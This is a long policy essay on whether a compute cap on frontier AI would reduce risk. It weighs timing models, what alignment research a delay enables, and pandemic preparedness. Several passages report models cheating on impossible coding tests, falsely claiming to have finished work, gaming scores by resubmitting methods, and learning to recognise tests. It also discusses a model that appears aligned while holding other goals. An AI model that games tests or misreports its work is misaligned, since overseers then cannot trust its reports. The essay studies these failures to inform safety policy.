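Bostrom advises moving quickly towards a deployable system, then pausing briefly before deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He assumes that safety research goes fastest when researchers can work on the actual system. In one of his scenarios, where such a system is ten years away and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best policy would bring the launch forward by almost nine years. MIRI's cap would do roughly the opposite, imposing the delay while systems are still much weaker. But a late pause is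 useful only if someone can carry it out. A company could pause for as long as its lead over competitors lasts, though Bostrom puts current leads at "a small number of months". For a longer pause, he considers an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a limited time, which would need much of the same inspection as a cap.

People's interests also conflict, which the average doesn't show. Someone aged 85 loses far more by waiting than someone aged 20, and a person who is poor or in pain has less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would mean launching even earlier. He thinks concern for relatives changes little, since people love their parents as well as their children.

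The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong thread expects people to quote the surgery comparison in support of acceleration, although the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Someone replies that the person-affecting view is one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth examining by itself. Bostrom agrees that his models do not support any particular policy on their own. They do show that delay would lead to deaths, which supporters of a cap should count. But the 97 percent figure depends on assuming a life expectancy of 1,400 years and treating human extinction as no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

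### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of future people, reject that last assumption. If humanity could survive for a million years, a ten-year delay would take away one part in 100,000 of its future. At a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, lowering the risk by 0.0006 percentage points would make up for the loss. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can in theory be best from this point of view, if they lower existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential.

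The proviso matters a great deal for a cap that is likely to fail. Longtermists have almost no reason to value postponement alone, since ten years are trivial next to a million. By the same arithmetic, even a tiny reduction in risk is worth giving up a decade, and a tiny increase is worse than losing one. For longtermists, the value of a cap therefore depends almost entirely on the break-even test. A cap that leaves even slightly more danger when it fails would be a serious mistake, however many people enjoyed the extra years.

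Waiting is also risky if something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the one-time risk of deploying a superintelligence that would then remove the background risk. The best time to deploy is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by a proportion equal to the yearly background risk. Bostrom's timing model uses nearly the same rule, but with an individual's yearly chance of dying (2.5 percent) in place of humanity's yearly chance of extinction.

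The gap between the two hazards explains most of the disagreement about how long to wait. Suppose the AI risk starts at 40 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year. If we assume a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, Binder's rule would have humanity wait about 36 years, until the AI risk was below 1 percent. With a background risk of 1 percent a year, the wait would be about 15 years, until the AI risk was 9 percent. In Bostrom's person-affecting version, the wait was seven years.

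Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Leaders who want to live to see the benefits may therefore be tempted to end a cap sooner than is good for future generations, even if they fully understand the danger.

### A model of what a pause does

The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, goes further into where the danger comes from and how a pause might reduce it. Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The danger at any moment is a monthly hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens in that month if none has happened yet:

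hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State hazard comes from using existing models, and it adds up for as long as they run. Step hazard comes from training a model more capable than any that researchers have studied, and it grows with the size of each advance. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards at every later level of capability. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard by about 0.36.

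During a pause, developers stop training stronger models, so step hazard disappears. State hazard remains, because people keep using the existing models, but it falls as researchers learn more. When development resumes, each new step is less dangerous than it would have been. Gan puts three quarters of the leading country's full-speed hazard in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes roughly the last three months, so knowledge gained before then is particularly valuable.

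If two countries race and one is six months behind, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. Further delay reduces it by less, to 2.3 percent at 36 months and 1.5 percent at 48.

All of these figures rest on what Gan calls a substantive assumption, that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example through some defensive intervention. If the follower instead completes its own development, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent rather than 7 percent. In the model, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate, so its own transition stays very dangerous. The 79 percent is not comparable to the 80 percent for a race, because the risk from a race would also be higher than 80 percent if the follower's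 hazard continued. The longer pause would presumably still help, but far less than the headline figures suggest.

Sharing safety research would address part of the problem. If both countries did as much of it as the leader, the risk after a 12-month pause would fall by a further 22 percent, from 27 percent to about 21 percent. This still assumes that the first arrival ends both hazards.

In the model, even a cap that is likely to break can be worth having, because the countries keep whatever safety knowledge they gained if the pause collapses early. If a planned 24-month pause broke after 12 months and both countries went straight back to racing, the risk would be 27 percent, well above the planned 7 percent but far below 80. The pause would pass the break-even test even if it were certain to break down, as long as neither country had used the time to advance in secret.

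Some of this optimism comes from the way Gan built the model. Gan chose the rate at which researchers gain safety knowledge, rather than measuring it, to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project that requiring companies to demonstrate safety, with about a year's delay, would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The finding that a year helps a lot therefore mostly restates that judgment. The model also assumes that safety knowledge accumulates at the same rate however long the pause lasts, whereas Bostrom assumes that researchers solve the easiest problems first. In the model, step hazard depends on how much capability increases and not on how quickly, so a faster race after the pause is dangerous only because it leaves less time to learn. If speed itself causes accidents, the outcome of a breakdown would be worse than the model predicts.

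Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of real risk. They are most useful for identifying what the value of a year of delay depends on. The year is worth a lot if safety knowledge carries over to stronger systems and if a safe transition in the first country protects the others. If either condition fails, it may be worth very little.

### One co-author's estimates

A co-author of Plan A has published personal estimates of the chance of a "great future" under three policies. The estimates are 20 percent with no slowdown, 50 percent with ten years of crude slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps without exceptions for safety research, and 95 percent with ten years of a well-run Plan A. They are the judgments of someone who helped write the plan that comes out best, and no model or data set produced them.

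A great future is also a higher standard than avoiding catastrophe, since people could survive but live under a dictatorship. The figures therefore can't be converted directly into the risks used above, but the break-even test works on them in the same way. The 95 percent assumes that Plan A follows its scenario to the end, and the 50 percent may assume that the crude cap lasts the full ten years. If the crude cap had an even chance of breaking early, and the world then returned to a 20 percent chance of a great future, the overall chance would be 35 percent. If a break instead removed any chance of a great future, the overall chance would be 25 percent, still slightly better than with no slowdown. A well-run plan with the same odds of breaking and a 20 percent chance afterward would give about 58 percent.

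The co-author is less confident in crude caps than this calculation implies, and warns that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly governed can be worse than no slowdown. It could use up the political will for a later pause, or let chips pile up, which would make the next race faster. The 50 percent figure leaves out both effects unless the co-author already took them into account.

MIRI, whose own cap is closer to the crude version, would probably dispute the ranking. The co-author gives the well-run plan 45 points more than the crude cap for the same ten years, largely because researchers under that plan could study more capable systems and use them for safety work. If MIRI is right that such systems are too dangerous to build, much of that advantage disappears.

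## What alignment research can gain from the delay

A year of delay reduces the risk only if alignment researchers use it to learn something they would otherwise have learned too late. That takes people, compute for experiments, and models similar enough to the dangerous ones to be worth studying. The findings must also still hold for the systems developers build later. A compute cap provides time and may free up people and chips, but it restricts which models researchers can work with.

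Nobody has measured how much safety a month of research produces, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what one assumed rate would imply. In this scenario, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous per month as regulators allow, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. A company that spent all its compute on safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, the work would take almost three years.

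A long cap leaves room for much slower research. In the earlier example of an 8.4-year cap, researchers could finish the same work at about a sixth of Gan's rate. That assumes everything they learn carries over to later models. If only half of the halvings carried over, the danger would fall by a factor of 7.5 instead of 57.

A halt would free many of the people who now make AI more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. The International Science and Technology Center helped former Soviet nuclear researchers stay in peaceful jobs from 1994 onward, and they cite it as a precedent for keeping such people away from forbidden work. Governments could similarly pay AI researchers to move into alignment.

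A cap could also free up chips for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) assumes that a company at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. If a cap ended the capability research and safety researchers got all of that compute, their share would rise elevenfold. Without a requirement, though, a company would probably sell most of the freed compute to customers. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, but it has since disbanded the team that led the work. The AI Futures Project has suggested a binding minimum, such as 25 percent of compute for published safety research.

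### What researchers could still do

MIRI's draft would leave most current kinds of alignment research legal, at least at first.

| Work | Status under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Theory, and testing existing models | Allowed |
| Interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) | Allowed, unless it leads into restricted research |
| Training runs up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
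| Further training of existing models, up to 10^23 FLOP | Allowed; inspectors must approve runs above 10^22 |
| New models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval, using only methods on an official list |
| New models above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the Coalition Technical Body makes an exception |

An existing model with a trillion parameters could train on another 17 billion tokens before reaching the 10^23 limit, which is plenty for many experiments. For example, one team could train a hidden goal into a model and ask another team to find it.

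Researchers would have more trouble studying how problems arise. To find out whether different training data would have prevented a flaw in a frontier model, someone has to train a second model from scratch. A new model with 72 billion parameters would hit the draft's limit after training on about 2.3 trillion tokens. Very long reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success, could also exceed the limit on further training, so researchers might be unable to check whether a safety fix survives that much reinforcement learning.

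The list of approved methods could also slow alignment research. A new safety method would have to get onto the list before anyone could try it in a run above 10^22 FLOP. Officials would have to decide whether it was really a safety method, and Gan points out that legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable. MIRI's draft lets the Technical Body exempt safety evaluations from the limits, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one.

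*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tighter controls that governments could consider, such as monitoring AI researchers' computers and having developers include a ban on accelerating AI research in the rules for their models' behavior. Depending on its wording, such a ban could also stop models from helping with alignment research, because much of that work consists of inventing better training methods.

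### Belrose's objection

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023) that alignment research does badly when researchers have no capable models to study. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thought this had achieved very little. MIRI had admitted that its theoretical program failed, and a program that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started in 2016 turned out mostly irrelevant to modern AI.

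In her view, some of this work even did harm, because it taught people to expect AIs that rigidly maximize a fixed goal. She credited the progress since then to methods researchers developed on real language models, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. She therefore expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because nobody could run the experiments to refute them. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, also includes her concern that requiring government approval for safety research would slow it substantially, as the American drug regulator slows medical research.

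Others disputed her history. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom's early theoretical work got some things right, and even described something like the direction that alignment research later took. Another commenter argued that MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether alignment is easy, because if the problem is as hard as MIRI believes, its first attempts were likely to fail.

They also disagreed about what the newer methods had achieved. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes suggested that a model might learn to say nice things to the people who control it while having different goals. If so, researchers could not judge whether they had solved alignment by their success at making models polite.

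Under a cap imposed now, researchers would keep today's models, unlike in the situation Belrose described. Gan reports that Amodei thinks these models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan calls this a reason for optimism, but not a number regulators can rely on. The objection seems considerably weaker against a cap adopted in 2026 than against one adopted before 2020.

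The objection that alignment research needs new, more capable models could become stronger again if the cap lasted a long time. So far, each new generation of models has let researchers test whether their ideas hold for more capable ones. Under a cap, they could still compare the old generations, but they would have no new one to test their ideas on.

MIRI has its own reason to doubt how much today's models can teach. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers could see those problems only in models too dangerous to build. One compromise proposed in the 2023 debate was to keep developing AI and pause just before it becomes dangerous, when the models would be most informative. But Astral Codex Ten noted that people may not know when that moment has come.

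### Safety effort and the safety tax

One Plan A co-author estimated a 95 percent chance of a great future with a well-run slowdown, but only 50 percent with a crude compute cap. The same co-author thinks the number of years is a poor measure of a slowdown, because five years could reduce the risk far more than ten if researchers used them better.

The co-author wants to get as much safety work as possible out of AI systems. Solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. A ten-year cap would provide only ten of those years with today's number of human researchers. With ten times as many, it would provide at most a hundred, and probably fewer, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Many fast AI systems could perhaps do the remaining work.

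Scher and colleagues reject this shortcut. They argue that more capable systems would be more likely to solve the problem but also more dangerous to create.

The co-author also wants researchers to study the right kind of AI. If the world had paused before the transformer was invented, researchers might have had to discard most of what they learned. The same could happen if new designs replaced today's language models during or after a cap. Even within one design, findings may transfer poorly from weak models to strong ones, so the co-author would let capability rise fairly early in the slowdown and spend the remaining time at that higher, more relevant level.

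Finally, developers need to be able to accept a "safety tax", a loss of efficiency in return for a safer design. Many current models reason in written words before they answer, and people can read that text for signs of trouble. A model might reason more efficiently in its own internal numbers (AI researchers call this neuralese), but nobody could read them. If each side of an agreement could verify what the other was doing, they could ban neuralese and use extra compute to make up for the lost efficiency.

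A falling cap makes it harder for developers to use readable designs that need more compute. If g is 3, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years. Training an older, more readable design with the original 10^24 FLOP would then be illegal, even though the result would be no more capable than the newer models the cap allows. To comply, a developer would have to accept a much weaker model or switch to the more efficient design. If the most efficient designs are also the hardest to read, the cap would steer developers towards the AI that is hardest to check.

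Safety experiments on existing models would be limited in the same way. If regulators also cut the limit on further training to a third each year, after five years researchers could train the trillion-parameter model on only about 70 million tokens, down from 17 billion.

Regulators could soften this by measuring capability as well as compute, and by allowing larger runs for designs that are demonstrably less efficient. MIRI's list of approved methods could also exclude unreadable ones, although MIRI intends the list mainly to catch forbidden research. These measures all require technically competent regulators, whereas supporters like a simple compute limit partly because inspectors only have to count compute.

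### How quickly AI can do the work

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides some evidence on how fast alignment research can go. In the study, AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

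For each problem, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the result. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five tests of the misbehavior and rejected methods that made it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

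For each of the ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but they left much of the misbehavior in place. In two of the sycophancy runs, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 people, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake that idea. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

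The comparison favors the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest, and suggest that people should choose the tests while agents search for methods. But the agents are cheap. Five of them working for two days, at about $4 an hour each, cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training.

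In a further test, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on a simulated audit of the ten problems to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This test is closer to what developers would want from automated alignment, because a weaker model was improving a stronger one.

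MIRI's cap would allow experiments this small. Half an hour on one such chip comes to roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, and 1,600 of these runs would total less than a third of the 10^22 FLOP that anyone could use without approval. But the agents depended on a frontier model, Opus 4.8. If governments had adopted the draft when MIRI published it in November 2025, that model would never have existed and nobody could have done the study. A cap adopted after its release would let researchers keep using it, provided they kept access and the rules for models allowed the work. Starting the cap later would therefore have helped this kind of research, although MIRI would say that the extra capability was not worth the danger.

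The results may be weak evidence about harder problems. All ten failures had public tests, and Chen and colleagues warn that dangerous failures may be too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for them. Others may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. The study also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning.

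### Whether people can check the results

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research were trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically unreliable. Training an AI to please human reviewers on such tasks teaches it to avoid the mistakes they notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss.

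One of these tasks is combining the evidence. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten fail because of a shared mistaken assumption, that chance is at least 5 percent. AI researchers that are copies of one model are particularly likely to share assumptions, and they can produce so many papers that reviewers struggle to see which results depend on each other.

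Recent models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on tests 45 percent of the time when given impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. Developers can measure this because they know the task is impossible, so any claim of success must be false. They have no such check when a model reports that its successor is aligned.

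Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a method the study reported, but the researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. In the larger experiments, they also had to reject methods that made a model better at recognizing when it was being tested, since such a model might behave well only during tests.

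A delay would help with some of these errors. Physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. Under a cap, alignment researchers would have years to repeat each other's experiments and discover shared mistakes. Without one, they may have only months before developers deploy the next model based on the first results. But Bowkis and colleagues note that in alignment the decisive test, deploying a very capable system, is itself dangerous. More time cannot replace that test, but it could leave people with fewer false beliefs when they run it.

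### Making people smarter

MIRI's leaders, including its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, have suggested that biologists use a long halt to find ways to raise human intelligence. The smarter people who resulted would do alignment research in place of AIs, and unlike AIs, they would start out with human motives. MIRI has no detailed schedule for the halt as a whole. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) holds that the question of what to do during a long moratorium "can mostly be pushed to the future".

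A cap may not last long enough for human intelligence enhancement to help alignment research. If parents selected embryos for genes associated with intelligence, the children would need at least 20 to 25 years to become researchers. Editing genes in adults or connecting brains to computers might eventually produce faster results, but nobody has shown that either makes healthy people much better at research.

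In the earlier example, with a g of 3, the cap would fail when the first of these children were eight years old. To make it last 25 years, governments would have to slow algorithmic progress to a g of about 1.45. If the agreement also had a 50 percent chance of failing in each decade, it would have only an 18 percent chance of lasting 25 years. Alexander, who regards genetic enhancement as the only other technology that could change humanity's prospects as much as AI, wrote in 2023 that it is even easier to ban. If the agreement broke down, the smarter people would remain, but some of them might choose to build superintelligence instead of making it safe.

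### What would be left when the cap breaks

Published findings would remain available if the agreement broke down. Chen and colleagues, for instance, have released their code and tests, which any developer could use in a renewed race. Work that a company or government kept secret would help only its owner. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring both sides to do matched safety research, an option *Agreements Have a Clock* considers.

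Developers also have to be willing to use the findings. Frontier training compute has been quadrupling every year, and if g is 3, better algorithms also triple its effect each year. A company that accepted a tenfold safety tax, using ten times the compute to make its system safe, would therefore fall about 11 months behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, a lead that a tax of between 2.3 and 5.2 would use up. If the cap broke and a similar race resumed, developers might not use a safe design that needed much more compute. Researchers who expect a breakdown thus have good reason to spend the delay reducing the compute that safe designs need, even if a lasting agreement would let developers use the more demanding ones.

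Researchers would have stronger evidence that the delay had been useful if they could reliably find flaws that another team had hidden in a model, or if their fixes survived long further training. More papers or higher scores on familiar tests would be weak evidence. Researchers could also test whether a method developed on one generation of models works unchanged on a newer one. Chen and colleagues propose a similar test in which a forecaster predicts the problems of one generation using only what people knew about the previous one.

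A cap would leave plenty of past generations for this exercise. If forecasts made from each generation had correctly predicted the next one's problems, developers would have some reason to trust a forecast about the first model they trained after the cap broke down. If the forecasts had kept failing, policymakers could have a clear warning, while the cap was still in force, that the research did not yet apply to stronger systems.

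## Preparing for engineered pandemics during the delay

Building pandemic defenses is one of the safer ways to use a delay, provided governments can finish them in time. Stockpiled respirators protect people from an engineered disease whatever kind of AI helped to design it, whereas alignment findings may not apply to the AI that developers build after a cap breaks.

### The adaptation buffer

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can do it. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget gets a better model each year. The biggest spenders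 therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and smaller groups get it later.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between an AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments should concentrate on using the buffer, because they cannot keep a given level of capability from attackers forever. She would still delay wide release for a while to lengthen it.

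A cap can also lengthen the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to small groups. Suppose the capability first appears in a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and small groups can afford 10^23. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that computation per dollar doubles about every two years. If algorithmic progress also divides the compute needed by 3 each year (g = 3), the cost of the capability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, and small groups reach it in 4.8 years. If restrictions on research halved the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, they would need 7.7 years. If chip controls also kept cheaper hardware from them, they would need 12.6 years.

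However, Toner's buffer begins when defenders can see clearly from a frontier model what is coming. If nobody is allowed to train that model, defenders have more time but less warning, and they may spend that time preparing for the wrong threat.

Open models limit the benefit further. Regulators cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can monitor its use or enforce safeguards once it runs on local hardware. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun. She also wrote that a task often goes from needing a world-class cluster to running on a gaming chip within a couple of years. If that holds here, this buffer ends around 2027, with or without a cap. A cap adopted now would mostly buy time against capabilities that models do not yet have.

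The cap might not cover every relevant model, either. MIRI's draft exempts narrow applications, and regulators would have to decide whether AI tools that design proteins count as narrow. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that filters on such tools may never guarantee safety, because even the most advanced models cannot reliably predict whether a new protein is harmful. It recommends building systems that respond to an outbreak faster than it can spread.

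### How much AI helps a novice

The best evidence on the present danger comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model virus production, using a harmless virus.

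Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

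So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of participants with AI and 12 percent without it would complete the sequence. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what ordinary novices could do, but weak evidence against a modest benefit.

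The study is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks and developers have released several generations since. SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Missing hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and better models could remove the obstacle of wrong advice.

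AI developers have become more worried about their own models. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites a 2026 safety report which found that several companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but that it falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The companies are judging their own products, mostly using tests that involve no laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found that such tests can overstate what a novice achieves in the laboratory.

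### Screening orders for DNA

Many biologists order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Many large suppliers already screen these orders voluntarily by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checking who the customer is, and refusing or reporting suspicious requests.

On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research money. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, and violators can lose that funding for up to five years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the lab. It does not cover privately funded buyers. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close that gap,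 and NTI wants a combined version to pass early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

Screening costs governments little, because suppliers do most of it and, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes, several screening tools are free. But funding for oversight is uncertain. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure whether the federal standards institute will get enough funding to do so much work so quickly.

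Wider coverage will take longer. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (June 2026) sets a target of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and another of 90 percent recognizing dangerous sequences in realistic tests. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* counts about 34 percent of the world's suppliers in China, so American rules alone cannot meet these targets. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. A compute cap would already require Washington and Beijing to negotiate, and adding screening to the agenda would take little extra effort.

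Screening may also lose some of its value over time. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that advances in biotechnology and AI already call for better screening methods. Their organization, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, says it would make screening a lower priority if screening stopped being effective. The three also know of nobody who works full time on securing benchtop machines.

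### Finding an outbreak early

Someone could engineer a disease that spreads widely before its victims feel ill, so doctors would notice it too late. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known germ, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, worked out how much sequencing the United States would need to catch such a disease. Each day, laboratories would read 145 billion short pieces of genetic material from aircraft wastewater at ten major international airports, and 16 million longer pieces from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. Existing efforts are roughly at the pilot stage and far smaller.

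*The Four Pillars*, a 2025 biodefense plan, estimates that a first robust detection system would cost less than about $100 million a year and could be running by the end of 2027 with a concerted effort. The system is meant to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, they take nine doublings, or 27 days, to grow from 0.1 percent of the population to half, so laboratories would have to find the disease when about one person in a thousand had been infected. A month's warning is useful mainly to a country that already has its protective equipment.

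### Respirators and clean air

Most of that equipment would be elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. *The Four Pillars* recommends models that keep out at least 99 percent of particles. They last more than ten years in storage, and each filter can be used for six months. If two people wear masks that also filter exhaled air at that level, the exposure between them falls by a factor of 10,000.

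Studies cited in the plan suggest that between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes to maintain power, water, hospitals and other essential services. The plan proposes a stockpile of 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. But it also gives a typical price of up to $50, and at $50 the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion. Some foreign manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5, so a large order might bring the price down. Either way, governments would not have to wait for an invention, because the respirators already exist.

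Workers also need somewhere safe to take their masks off. Patel and colleagues recommend that every vital workplace have enough air-cleaning equipment to provide the equivalent of 2.5 complete air changes an hour, which portable filters can already do.

Far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that kills germs and appears to be safe around people, might do much more. In one laboratory study it reduced airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent, as much as 184 air changes an hour would. But Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, from March 2025, reports that researchers lack convincing evidence from real buildings. The lamps don't need regulatory approval, so no regulator vouches for them, and manufacturers don't want to pay for trials that would help their competitors equally. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* adds that the lamps still cost more than conventional ultraviolet systems,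 and that researchers need to study their effects on eyes and indoor air pollution.

The non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity has planned a research program that resembles the three phases of drug testing, but it gives no completion date that governments could rely on. Drugs commonly take six years or more to complete those phases, and the lamps would still need to be installed afterward.

Even widespread installation of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would not stop every disease. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* estimates that together they would reduce transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68 percent. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. A 68 percent cut would lower that to four to six, so the outbreak would continue. The same cut would stop a disease that each infected person passes to two or three others.

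### Faster vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. Governments and health organizations have since set a goal of cutting that time to 100 days. The Biden administration's pandemic plan of September 2021 proposed spending about $24 billion on vaccines to meet that goal, as part of a $65 billion program over seven to ten years. The plan also aimed to have enough doses for all Americans within 130 days.

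Even that would be too slow for the outbreak described above unless other measures slowed its spread. Suppose laboratories detect the disease when 0.1 percent of the population is infected, and the government wants fewer than 10 percent infected when the doses are ready 130 days later. Infections can then double at most about six or seven times, or once every 20 days instead of every three. Respirators, clean air and people staying at home would have to slow the spread that much.

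Vaccine developers also have to know roughly what to prepare for. According to *The Four Pillars*, it is hopeless to make a vaccine in advance for everything a determined attacker might create. Toner suggests broader products, such as a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine. These are hard scientific problems, so seven to ten years may be optimistic.

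### What each length of cap would allow

The table assumes that a cap and a serious effort on all these defenses begin together in January 2027. Plans written in 2025 allowed roughly two years to finish the work by the end of 2027, so this later start moves the finish to about the end of 2028.

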